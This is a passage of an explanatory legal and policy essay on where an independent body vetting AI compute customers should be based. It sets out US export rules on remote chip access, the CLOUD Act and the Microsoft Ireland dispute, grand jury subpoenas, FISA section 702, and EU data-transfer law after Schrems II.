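# Where a body that vets AI compute customers should be located, and whether it could refuse governments' demands for its records

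## What the vetting body would hold, and why its location matters

Training and running advanced AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which many developers rent from compute providers, usually cloud companies or data-center operators, instead of buying. A provider's customer list is therefore valuable to any government that wants to know who is building powerful AI, or wants to keep a rival country's companies from using its own country's chips. To check those customers, researchers and American officials have borrowed from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who a client is and who owns the client before it opens an account.

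In one version of the idea, an independent vetting body between the providers and the governments would check the identity and ownership of anyone who wants to rent a large amount of compute, keep the evidence in its own files, and give regulators only its conclusions. No such body exists. Where American export law now calls for checks on compute customers, the companies that sell the chips and run the data centers must carry them out.

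Suppose a company registered in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months. The provider would send the company to the vetting body, which would ask for incorporation papers, a list of shareholders and an account of what the chips are for. Its analysts would trace the company's ownership to its ultimate parent, which no other company owns, and check where that parent is headquartered. The regulator would then receive a short statement, for instance that the ultimate parent is headquartered outside any country under an American arms embargo. The shareholder list and the analysts' notes would stay with the body.

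One reason to have a separate body vet customers is that the largest cloud companies also develop AI models, so a customer who explains its plans to one of them may be informing a competitor. Another is that a customer can split an order among several providers so that none of them sees its full size. A body that served all the providers could add up the pieces.

A regulator who sees only the body's conclusions has to trust them. Sooner or later one will look wrong, and the regulator will ask for the file. Customers will have less reason to confide in the body if its charter lets regulators open files in such cases, but regulators will have a reason to go to court if the charter forbids it. The promise to pass on conclusions and keep the files can therefore be relied on only as far as the body has the legal power to refuse, which depends on which states have power over it.

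### From research proposals to the November 2026 rule

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the American government to set a compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers and to revise it as the technology changed. They also wanted the government to have providers keep records and report high-risk customers. They argued that renting out compute allows finer control than selling it, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

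The next year, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues, proposed four jobs for providers: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. It also concluded that, without reading a customer's code or data, most providers can use information they already have to get an indication of whether a job is a large training run or the everyday use of a finished model, and how much compute it has used. In both proposals, the providers hold the records and report to the government. If a separate vetting body held the records instead, someone would have to decide where to keep them, which neither proposal had to address.

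In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately own them. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested on a January 2021 presidential order about attacks launched from rented American servers and on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final rule, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order on the first day of his new term.

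Customer checks returned through the rules on chip exports. In January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the terms on which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, would license the sale of certain chips to China. One condition in the Federal Register text is that the company that finally receives the chips must have "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

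That left chips in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the bureau concluded that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The bureau repeated that position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent time on one in another country. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Megaspeed International and other firms put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

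The bureau moved to close the gap with an interim final rule, a kind of regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it, which has been in force since 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's central provision, a new section 744.24 of the American export regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data center, in any country, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed group includes China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm.

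"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in American export rules. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working on. The standard H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824 (989 × 16). It takes 759 H100s to exceed the threshold, or about 334 of Nvidia's later B200s, which have roughly 36,000 TPP each.

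This threshold is low by the standards of AI development. Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. President Biden's 2023 order asked developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and 758 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need over ten years to perform that many operations. A vetting body that used the November threshold would keep files on mid-sized companies and perhaps universities, as well as the few firms at the frontier.

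The count covers a single data center or a group of linked ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. On that description, a customer that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers would control 3,500 chips without crossing the threshold at any of them, and no single provider could see the total. This is probably the best practical argument for a central body, and it also means the body's files would reveal more than any provider's.

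As part of complying with the licence requirement, data centers, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters must "perform robust due diligence on their customers", according to the opening summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the embargoed countries or Macau. Whether a customer triggers the licence requirement depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the company doing the checking must also look at minority owners and other forms of control. Declining to look is a poor defence, because American export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer it from a person's conscious disregard of the facts.

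The checker must also record what the chips are for, because commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt from the licence requirement. The control also applies when a data center changes its use after the original export, so the checker has to keep its records on each customer current, including who owns the customer, since that may change within months.

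Data centers that were already providing significant compute to the listed companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule separately requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if they submit monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). All of this could still change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

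### What a file would contain, and who would want it

A vetting body that did this work properly would have a file on each customer recording its owners, its ultimate parent, how much compute it rents and from whom, and the purpose it gave. The ownership section would include shareholder agreements, the principal owners' passports, and papers showing who can appoint the directors, because control does not always follow shareholding. Where a company is headquartered can also be a matter of judgement. A company may move its registered office to Singapore while its founders and most of its engineers stay in Beijing, and the file would show how the analysts decided which location to treat as its headquarters.

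The file would also contain suspicions. An analyst might note that two supposedly unrelated customers share an address, or that a third party pays the bills, and conclude that a customer is probably a front for someone else. Such notes are often wrong. Investigators would most like to read this part of the file, and it could also do an innocent customer the most harm.

The US Commerce Department would want these files to test the body's conclusions and decide licence applications. Other agencies would be interested too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Old files would matter too. Morrison Foerster point out that the bureau makes "significant but contestable assertions"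 in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. If the bureau acts on those assertions, records of who rented what in 2024 or 2025 become evidence.

The same files could show the Chinese government which Chinese companies rent compute abroad, through which intermediaries, and which of them the United States is likely to cut off next. They could also show who gave ownership papers to an organisation that reports to American regulators. Files on American and European customers would show how much compute rival developers are renting and roughly what for.

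The host state, meaning the country where the body has its seat or, in some cases, an office or data center, has any government's usual interest in tax, fraud and crime. The November rule gives some host states a further interest, because the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower standing in the American export-control system. A Malaysian trade minister reading this warning would want to know which of the country's data centers serve Chinese companies before the US government found out. If the body were based in Malaysia, it would be an obvious source for that information.

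### Five links between a state and the body

Compelled access is a government's use of legal force to obtain records from whoever holds them. The government may use a search warrant, a subpoena (an order to hand over documents or testify) or an administrative demand from a regulator. For any of these to work, it needs leverage over the vetting body or someone close to it. That leverage can come from the body's place of incorporation, its branches and members, the location of its records, its staff, or its suppliers.

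The body's seat is its place of incorporation, the country under whose law it exists and where it has its headquarters. This is usually the strongest link, because the legislature there can change the law the body operates under, and the courts can order its directors to act, fine them, or replace them. A body in dispute with that government cannot easily leave, since moving means founding a new organisation and transferring the files, which the government may forbid.

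Branches and members in other countries expose the body to legal demands from those countries. A branch office is legally part of the organisation that opened it, so a court with power over the branch may address its order to the whole organisation. A subsidiary is a separate company, but an order to it may still reach the body's records. American courts ask whether the party before them has "possession, custody or control" of a record, wherever it is stored, and the CLOUD Act, the 2018 American law on data that communications and cloud companies hold overseas, uses the same test. "Control" can cover documents that a company has the right to demand from an affiliate abroad, and some American courts ask only whether the company could obtain them in practice.

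If compute providers own or govern the body, which is a natural way to pay for it, their home governments matter. A member's home government can order it to hand over whatever the body has sent it, or pressure it to vote for a policy of cooperating more with governments.

A state has physical power over records stored in its territory. Police with a warrant can enter a data center and take the disks, whatever the nationality of the organisation that owns them. If the disks are encrypted and the keys are in another country, the police cannot read them, though they may then turn to anyone within reach who can unlock them. Backups are exposed in the same way, as are records on a laptop that an analyst takes through an airport.

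A state can order individual staff members to hand over records if they are its citizens or are on its territory, and it can punish them if they refuse. An analyst who works in Geneva may still be vulnerable because she has parents in Shanghai or a house in Virginia. If the law also requires secrecy, the body may never learn that an employee has copied a file, and its lawyers will have no chance to object.

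A government can reach the body through its suppliers, which are easy to overlook. The body will need servers, email, software, a bank and an insurer, and the leading companies for several of these are American. A government can order a cloud company to hand over the records it stores for the body. It can also forbid suppliers to serve the body. This would not give the government any records, but the body may become more willing to negotiate if it cannot open its email or pay salaries.

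The choice of seat settles only the first of these links, and the other four depend on decisions about hiring, purchasing and where to open offices. If the body were incorporated in a neutral country but had a Washington branch and an American cloud supplier, the United States would have at least two routes to its files.

### When two states give opposite orders

Several states can have legal power over the body at once, so their orders may conflict. An American court might demand a file that the law of the body's host country forbids it to release. A law that prohibits giving certain information to foreign authorities outside agreed channels is called a blocking statute. It gives the body a reason to refuse, but the American court may not accept that reason, and the body then faces a penalty in one country or the other.

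Judges deal with such conflicts partly through comity, the respect a court gives to another country's laws and interests. Comity leaves the judge discretion. An American judge may weigh how important the documents are, whether there is another way to get them, and how likely the foreign government is to punish the body for handing them over, and may still order it to do so.

The agreed way for a state to obtain records held abroad is normally mutual legal assistance, a treaty process in which it asks the authorities where the records are to collect them. Those authorities decide whether to do so under their own law. This protects the vetting body from direct foreign orders if the foreign state is willing to use the process. The process is often slow, which is one reason prosecutors look for a company in their own country that they can order to produce the records instead.

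Some organisations have a stronger protection called inviolability, which is granted by treaty. It bars a state from searching, seizing or interfering with an organisation's premises, property or archives, and often obliges the state to protect them against others. International organisations commonly obtain it from their host state through a treaty called a headquarters agreement. The agreement usually adds immunity from legal process, which stops the host's courts from hearing claims against the organisation unless it consents. An ordinary company or charity has neither protection, so a vetting body would need a state willing to grant them. The agreement would bind only that host state, and not a third country where the body has a branch, an employee or a supplier.

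## The United States: the CLOUD Act and the Microsoft dispute that produced it

The United States is the government most likely to demand a vetting body's files, since American export rules now create much of the need for vetting. Its best-known tool for obtaining records stored abroad is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. Congress passed it in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails it kept in Ireland. Microsoft had argued that an American judge has no power to order a seizure in another country, and a vetting body with servers in Geneva or Singapore would want to argue the same.

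### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug-trafficking investigation. The judge issued it under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs how officials obtain messages and customer records from the companies that hold them. Microsoft gave investigators the account information it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on servers in Dublin. Its American staff could have copied the emails from the United States.

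The government argued that a warrant of this kind works like a subpoena, because officers serve it on the company and its employees collect the material, without officers entering a building. American courts had long held that a subpoena covers whatever its recipient controls, including records abroad. Microsoft replied that Congress had used the word "warrant", that American warrants have no force on foreign soil, and that copying a customer's private messages in Dublin would be a search in Ireland. The Irish government told the appeals court that it would consider a request under its mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States.

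Two judges in New York sided with the government in 2014, and Microsoft accepted a contempt finding so that it could appeal. In July 2016 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled for Microsoft. American statutes are presumed to apply only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise. The court reasoned that the Stored Communications Act mainly protects users' privacy, and that this privacy would be invaded in Dublin, where Microsoft would access the emails. Judges elsewhere declined to follow this ruling in cases about Google, whose systems moved data between countries automatically. Under the Second Circuit's approach, investigators might not have known which foreign government to ask for the data.

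The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. Within a month Congress, with Microsoft's support, had put the CLOUD Act into a large spending bill, and prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the Act. On 17 April the Court ruled that the new law had made the case moot (Congressional Research Service, *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act*). It never decided whether Microsoft had been right about the earlier law.

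### How the Act works

The CLOUD Act's central provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2713, requires a provider of an "electronic communication service" or a "remote computing service" to preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records in its possession, custody or control, whether that material is stored inside or outside the United States. The lawyers Bitkower and Orpett wrote that this resolved the central question in the Microsoft case. For an order to succeed, the recipient must be one of these providers, an American court must have power over it, the data must be within its control, and the government must have used the right procedure.

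An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive messages, so the term covers telephone and email companies. A remote computing service offers computer storage or processing to the public, as cloud companies do. Neither definition depends on the provider's nationality, so a French or Singaporean cloud company can be covered.

The Act's reach over foreign companies is limited by personal jurisdiction, the court's power over the party before it. Under the US Constitution, a court can give orders to a foreign company only if the company has enough contact with the United States to make this fair. The CLOUD Act did not change this test. US courts always have jurisdiction over a company incorporated in Delaware. They may also have jurisdiction over a foreign company that has an American branch or deliberately seeks American business, for matters connected with that activity.

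Control was easy to establish in Microsoft's case because staff in the United States could retrieve the emails. It is harder to judge when an American parent has a European subsidiary with its own staff and encryption keys. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened a cloud of this sort in January 2026, and its representatives told a French parliamentary inquiry that no one outside Europe has operational control of it, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). A judge might accept that the parent cannot produce the data if only practical access matters, but might also consider legal rights and ask whether the parent can replace the subsidiary's directors and order them to cooperate.

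The procedure depends on the kind of data. To get the contents of messages, the government can obtain a warrant without telling the customer, or it can notify the customer and use a subpoena or another court order, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Cloud Act Establishes Framework to Access Overseas Stored Electronic Communications*. In practice prosecutors now seek warrants for content, because a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution protects email as it does letters. A warrant requires probable cause, which means good reason to believe the material contains evidence of a crime. For other customer records, a judge may issue an order on a weaker showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as a customer's name, address and means of payment. A judge can also forbid the provider to tell the customer about the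 demand.

That last power matters a great deal to a vetting body that keeps its files with an American cloud company. Prosecutors could serve the warrant on the company, and the body might learn of the warrant months later or never, unless it alone held the encryption keys and the government had to ask it for them.

### Whether a vetting body would be a provider

The Stored Communications Act's rules on remotely stored content probably would not cover a vetting body's main files. In the official text on GovInfo, those rules apply to material held "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services". A vetting body would collect documents to read them and reach a conclusion, and it would not offer storage to the public. A shareholder list that an analyst has studied and annotated is therefore not held solely for storage or processing.

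It is less clear whether the body's messaging system would make it a covered provider. In 2018 a federal judge in Washington held that the cruise line Royal Caribbean was a covered provider because it gave passengers internet access, even though its main business was cruises. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the court's reading covered any service that carries messages from one user to another. If a vetting body ran a portal on which customers and compute providers could write to each other, the same reasoning might cover their messages. Other courts have read the term more narrowly. In 2005 a federal judge in New York held that the airline JetBlue was not a communications provider merely because passengers could send it information through its website.

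The body's lawyers should not be reassured if the CLOUD Act does not apply to it. The Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, also protects customers by requiring officials to follow set procedures before they can obtain messages from a provider. An organisation outside that law is treated like any other business, and prosecutors can usually get a business's own records through less demanding procedures.

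### Orders that reach any business

A federal grand jury is a panel of citizens that investigates possible crimes under a prosecutor's guidance. It can issue subpoenas without probable cause or a judge's prior approval. The recipient can object in court, but the Supreme Court held in 1991 that a judge should reject an objection to relevance if there is any reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. Wilful violations of the export rules are crimes, so a prosecutor who suspects a front company has a reason to ask for the vetting body's file on it.

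The subpoena covers records abroad if the recipient controls them. American lawyers call this a "Bank of Nova Scotia subpoena", after a Canadian bank that American courts fined in the 1980s for withholding records from its Caribbean branches. Serving one on a foreign organisation with no American office may be difficult. But a separate federal law lets courts subpoena American citizens and residents abroad, so a court could demand a Geneva body's files from a single American analyst with access to them.

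The Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, can also inspect records and issue subpoenas under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations require companies to keep export records for five years and produce them on request. The November 2026 rule requires exporters and data centers to carry out due diligence on customers, so the department can very likely demand the records showing how they did it.

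Anyone drafting the contract between a compute provider and a vetting body therefore faces an awkward choice. If the provider has a right to see the file, American courts may hold that it controls the file and can be ordered to produce it. Without that right, the provider may be unable to prove that the body checked the customer properly. The Commerce Department could exploit this without going to court, by refusing licences to companies that rely on a body whose evidence the department cannot examine.

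National security letters are narrower because the FBI can send them only to certain kinds of business and for certain records. It does not need a judge's approval and can usually forbid recipients to disclose the letters. It can obtain subscriber details and call records from communications companies, and other laws allow letters to financial institutions and credit agencies. A vetting body's ownership files fall largely outside these categories, but the FBI could use letters to the body's telephone company and bank to find out whom its analysts called and who paid it, without seeing its files.

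### Section 702 after its repeal

Criminal process gives someone a chance to object, but Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives the person under surveillance none. It allows the intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from companies that American law can compel, without a separate court order for each person. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit their general procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The court can approve them for up to a year, and the government can then issue directives to companies. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

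A sunset clause, an expiry date written into the law itself, repealed section 702 on 12 June 2026. The repeal had little immediate effect because existing directives remain binding until they expire, and the court can still punish a company that disobeys them (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The court reportedly gave its latest approval in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Supporters want to revive the programme through the annual defence bill (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026), but Congress had not done so by early December.

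Before 2024, the companies that had to cooperate under section 702 included communications and cloud companies, and other communications businesses with access to messages. Peter Swire, a privacy-law scholar whose analysis Alston & Bird published, argued that a legal finding against section 702 would affect almost any company operating in both Europe and the United States. In 2024 Congress widened the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. The same wording appears in *50 U.S.C. § 1885*, among the neighbouring provisions that protect cooperating companies from lawsuits. Congress made exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants.

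CyberScoop reported that critics of the 2024 change argued it could greatly expand surveillance. The New York Times reported at the time that the government had sought the change after losing a secret court case about a data center. On a plain reading, the new wording covers the compute providers that a vetting body would serve, and the body itself if it has servers within American jurisdiction.

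The agencies would target a person, such as an executive in Shenzhen, and collect that person's communications, rather than ask for a customer's file by name. If the executive had emailed a shareholder list to the vetting body through an American service, the agencies would get the list too. They could also target a Swiss analyst at the body if they expected her correspondence to contain foreign intelligence. Most of a file arrives as email attachments, so the agencies might obtain much of its raw material this way. The analysts' private notes would be safer if they never left the body's own system.

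If Congress lets the remaining authority run out, officials will generally need a separate order from the surveillance court for each target of surveillance inside the United States, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many ordinary compute customers would not meet that test. Two Republican committee chairs have urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to make up for the lapse. One bill in Congress would extend section 702 unchanged. Another would narrow the definition of a provider and require a warrant before officials search the collected data for Americans' communications. The warrant requirement would not protect foreign customers. Foreigners' lack of protection was one of the grounds for the European Union's 2020 *Schrems II* ruling against an agreement on sending personal data to the United States.

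### When another country's law forbids disclosure

The CLOUD Act lets a provider that is ordered to disclose the contents of a customer's communications ask the court, within 14 days, to modify or cancel the order. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not an American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking a foreign country's law. The judge may agree only if disclosure would in fact break that law and the interests of justice favour the provider. In deciding this, the judge weighs the usual comity factors, along with the customer's and the provider's ties to the United States.

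But the foreign country must have an agreement with the United States under the Act, and its own law must give providers a similar right to object. These agreements let each side's authorities send certain orders directly to providers in the other country, without going through mutual legal assistance. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) presents them as the Act's main purpose, since foreign police had complained for years about how long it took to get evidence from American companies. The United Kingdom's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024.

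The motion is therefore of fairly little use. A country that signs an agreement promises to remove legal obstacles to the orders it covers, so a conflict is least likely where a provider can use the motion. A vetting body in London could not file it unless the body counted as a provider. Its cloud supplier could, but the supplier would decide how hard to fight for the body's files. Congress left the ordinary rules of comity in place for a body in a country without an agreement.

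A dispute over three Chinese banks shows how those rules work in a national-security case. American investigators believed that a Chinese company had been a front for a North Korean state entity, helping it earn hundreds of millions of dollars from coal and other minerals despite sanctions. In December 2017 they demanded the banks' records of the company's transactions since 2012. The Chinese government owned a substantial minority of each bank, and Chinese law forbade the banks to hand over the records except through the two countries' mutual legal assistance agreement, which the United States refused to use.

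Two of the banks had branches in the United States and received grand jury subpoenas. When opening the branches, they had signed agreements with the Federal Reserve accepting the authority of federal courts in banking matters. The third bank had no US branch, but it had an account at an American bank for handling dollar payments, and the Patriot Act of 2001 allows the Attorney General to subpoena foreign banks for records related to such an account. A district judge ordered all three to comply. When they did not, the judge held them in contempt and fined them $50,000 a day, but suspended the fines during the appeal, according to Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas* (2019).

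In *In re Sealed* (2019), the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the contempt orders. The court, in an opinion by Judge Tatel, accepted that the banks had acted in good faith and that complying would break Chinese law. Against this it weighed the importance of the records, the precision of the request and, above all, the American interest in hindering North Korea's nuclear programme. The penalties the banks feared in China seemed speculative, because the district judge had found no case of a Chinese state-owned company suffering severe consequences for obeying a foreign court.

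The banks might have won if the United States could have obtained the records through a treaty request, which the Chinese justice ministry promised to handle promptly. But American officials said they had made 50 requests to China for bank records over the previous decade and received nothing responsive to 35 of them, and that most of the other 15 replies were late or inadequate. The judges accepted that another request would be futile. In a similar case in 1987, the same court had refused to make a bank break foreign law on foreign soil, but that case was an ordinary criminal investigation, and a bank manager's testimony could provide some of the information.

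A vetting body would face several of the same difficulties. The US government treats advanced chips in Chinese hands as a national-security matter, the body's file might be the only full record of a customer's ownership, and a request for one customer's file would be highly specific. If the Commerce Department approved the body to check customers, the department could require it to promise to accept American courts' authority, as the Federal Reserve did with the banks. A host state could improve the body's chances by answering American treaty requests quickly, which would give a judge a workable alternative to ordering disclosure, and by enforcing its secrecy law, which would show the judge that the body faced a real penalty for complying. The judge would still have discretion to order disclosure.

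A fine of $50,000 a day comes to about $18 million a year, which a large bank can pay but a vetting body probably cannot. Ownership by a foreign government may not protect the body either. In a separate case, an unnamed company wholly owned by a foreign state argued that complying with a grand jury subpoena would make it violate its home country's law. The D.C. Circuit (2019) upheld a contempt order against the company with the same daily fine.

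A host state sometimes goes beyond threatening penalties and seizes the records itself. In 1983 an American judge was fining the Swiss commodity trading company Marc Rich $50,000 a day for withholding records when the Swiss authorities seized documents to stop the company from handing them over. The fines continued and eventually totaled about $21 million. The seizure kept the documents in Switzerland but did not protect the company's business in America.

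### What Microsoft told the French parliament

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that data Microsoft handled for UGAP, a central purchasing agency for French public bodies, would never go to the American government without the French authorities' consent, and he said he could not. He explained that Microsoft rejects badly founded requests but must comply with valid ones, and that it needs the American authorities' permission before it tells the customer. He added that such a transfer had never happened, as heise's *Not sovereign* reported.

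Newspapers across Europe quoted the admission, but it was predictable from the text of the CLOUD Act. Carniaux's claim that such a disclosure had never happened is more informative, and Microsoft has since made it more precise. In May 2026, Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry under oath that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities, but that there had been one case involving private companies in the previous three years. This is consistent with Carniaux's claim, since Carniaux was asked about public-sector data. A vetting body that was neither French nor public would be in the same category as the private companies, for which Microsoft has reported one case.

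One case in three years suggests that American officials rarely obtain business customers' data from Microsoft in this way, but it is weaker evidence about secret intelligence demands. At the same hearing, an AWS representative said that no request, secret or otherwise, had led the company to give the American government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. Google's representative said that American law allowed the company to publish only broad ranges for intelligence demands, such as 0 to 500, and that its French staff had no more exact figures. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, doubted that companies under secrecy orders could give exact counts.

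Past numbers also poorly predict how often officials would want a vetting body's files, because the body would collect exactly the information that American export officials need, whereas a French town hall's records seldom interest an American prosecutor. The Senate inquiry led to a bill requiring public buyers to choose cloud companies that foreign disclosure laws cannot reach. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025) describes how a Senate committee narrowed the bill to sensitive data and delayed its start until 2030, partly because such services can cost 25 to 40 percent more. A vetting body with a modest budget would face the same extra cost if it avoided American suppliers.

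### The case for the Act

Defenders of the CLOUD Act say it restored an old rule. Before the Second Circuit's 2016 decision, American companies routinely produced data from foreign servers in response to warrants, and courts had ordered banks and traders to produce foreign records for decades. Tatel made the same point about subpoenas in the Chinese banks case, where he wrote that federal courts "have long required the production of documents held abroad". A rule based on server location would also have let a company put evidence out of reach by moving it to a data center abroad, without better protecting the privacy of the person concerned.

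Other democracies have similar powers. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime that most European countries have joined, requires its members to be able to order people on their territory to produce computer data they possess or control. De Bilbao cited the European Union's 2023 regulation on electronic evidence, which lets authorities in one member state order a cloud provider in another to produce data wherever it is stored. A Canadian court has ordered the French company OVHcloud to produce data held outside Canada. De Bilbao also stressed the safeguards in American law, above all that a judge must find probable cause before the government can obtain content.

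The CLOUD Act's defenders are largely right about its reach, and a vetting body that moved from Washington to Brussels would exchange American production orders for European ones. They also describe the safeguards accurately for a warrant served on Microsoft, but neither a grand jury subpoena to the vetting body nor a records demand from the Commerce Department would require a finding of probable cause.

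## The European Union: the Schrems II ruling and limits on sending data abroad

A vetting body based in Brussels or Dublin would come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts the export of personal data. The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU wherever the people in their files live, so a shareholder in Shenzhen whose passport the body had copied would have the same rights as one in Lyon. It is less certain how far the law would help the body refuse an American demand, because most of the case law concerns companies that wanted to send data to America and had to show that they could do so lawfully.

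### What the Court of Justice decided in 2020

An organisation needs a legal ground to send personal data out of the EU. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Where there is none, most organisations use standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that commit the recipient to protecting the data.

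In 2013 Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to its American parent, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The complaint led the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, to annul the Commission's original adequacy decision for the United States in 2015. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, covered American companies that publicly committed to a set of privacy principles. The CJEU annulled that too on 16 July 2020, in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems*, usually called *Schrems II*.

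The judges found that American surveillance of foreigners, including under section 702, was not limited to what was strictly necessary. The rules set no clear limits on the surveillance programmes and gave foreigners no rights they could enforce against the authorities in court. Privacy Shield offered an ombudsperson, a State Department official who would look into Europeans' complaints. The Court did not accept the ombudsperson as a substitute for a judge, because the official belonged to the executive and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

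In its press release, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), the Court announced that standard contractual clauses remained valid. It accepted that a contract between two companies cannot bind the US government, but upheld the clauses because the recipient must warn the exporter if it can no longer comply with them, and the exporter must then suspend the transfers or end the contract. If the exporter continues the transfers, the national regulator must stop them.

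Under the ruling, an exporter that wants to use standard contractual clauses must first check whether officials in the destination country could obtain the data on terms that EU law would not accept, and whether the people concerned would have a real remedy. If either check fails, the exporter must add safeguards or not send the data. Even a vetting body with thirty staff would have to do this for its email provider, its payroll software provider and every other supplier that might send personal data abroad.

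### Where encryption helps

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published draft guidance in November 2020 on how to carry out these checks. Elvinger Hoss' *EDPB Recommendations 01/2020 and 02/2020 on transfers of personal data* describes a six-step method. The exporter first maps every transfer, including those a supplier makes to its own subcontractors. It then identifies the legal ground for each transfer, assesses the foreign country's law, adds safeguards if needed, completes any formalities and repeats the exercise from time to time.

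Encryption was the most important safeguard. According to a summary on JD Supra, the European Data Protection Board accepted that an American company could host or back up European data if the exporter encrypted it so that American authorities could not decrypt it. But the board could find no adequate technical safeguard for cases where a cloud company needs the data in readable form, or where another company in the same group opens it remotely for business purposes. Viewing a European file from abroad counts as a transfer even if nobody copies it, as the Irish regulator held when it fined TikTok in 2025 over access by staff in China.

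A vetting body in Brussels could therefore keep encrypted backups with an American cloud company, provided that it alone held the keys. Under this arrangement, it could not have the company search the files or run AI software on them, because the company's machines would normally have to decrypt them first. An American subsidiary whose analysts read the files in Washington would have the same problem, and the analysts could also be subpoenaed in the United States.

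The board's final guidance, issued in June 2021, was slightly less strict. It allows an exporter to proceed without extra safeguards if it can document that it has no reason to believe officials will apply the problematic law to its data in practice. An organisation that collects ownership papers from Chinese AI companies would find this much harder to show than a hotel chain, which may be able to.

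### The Data Privacy Framework and its American supervisors

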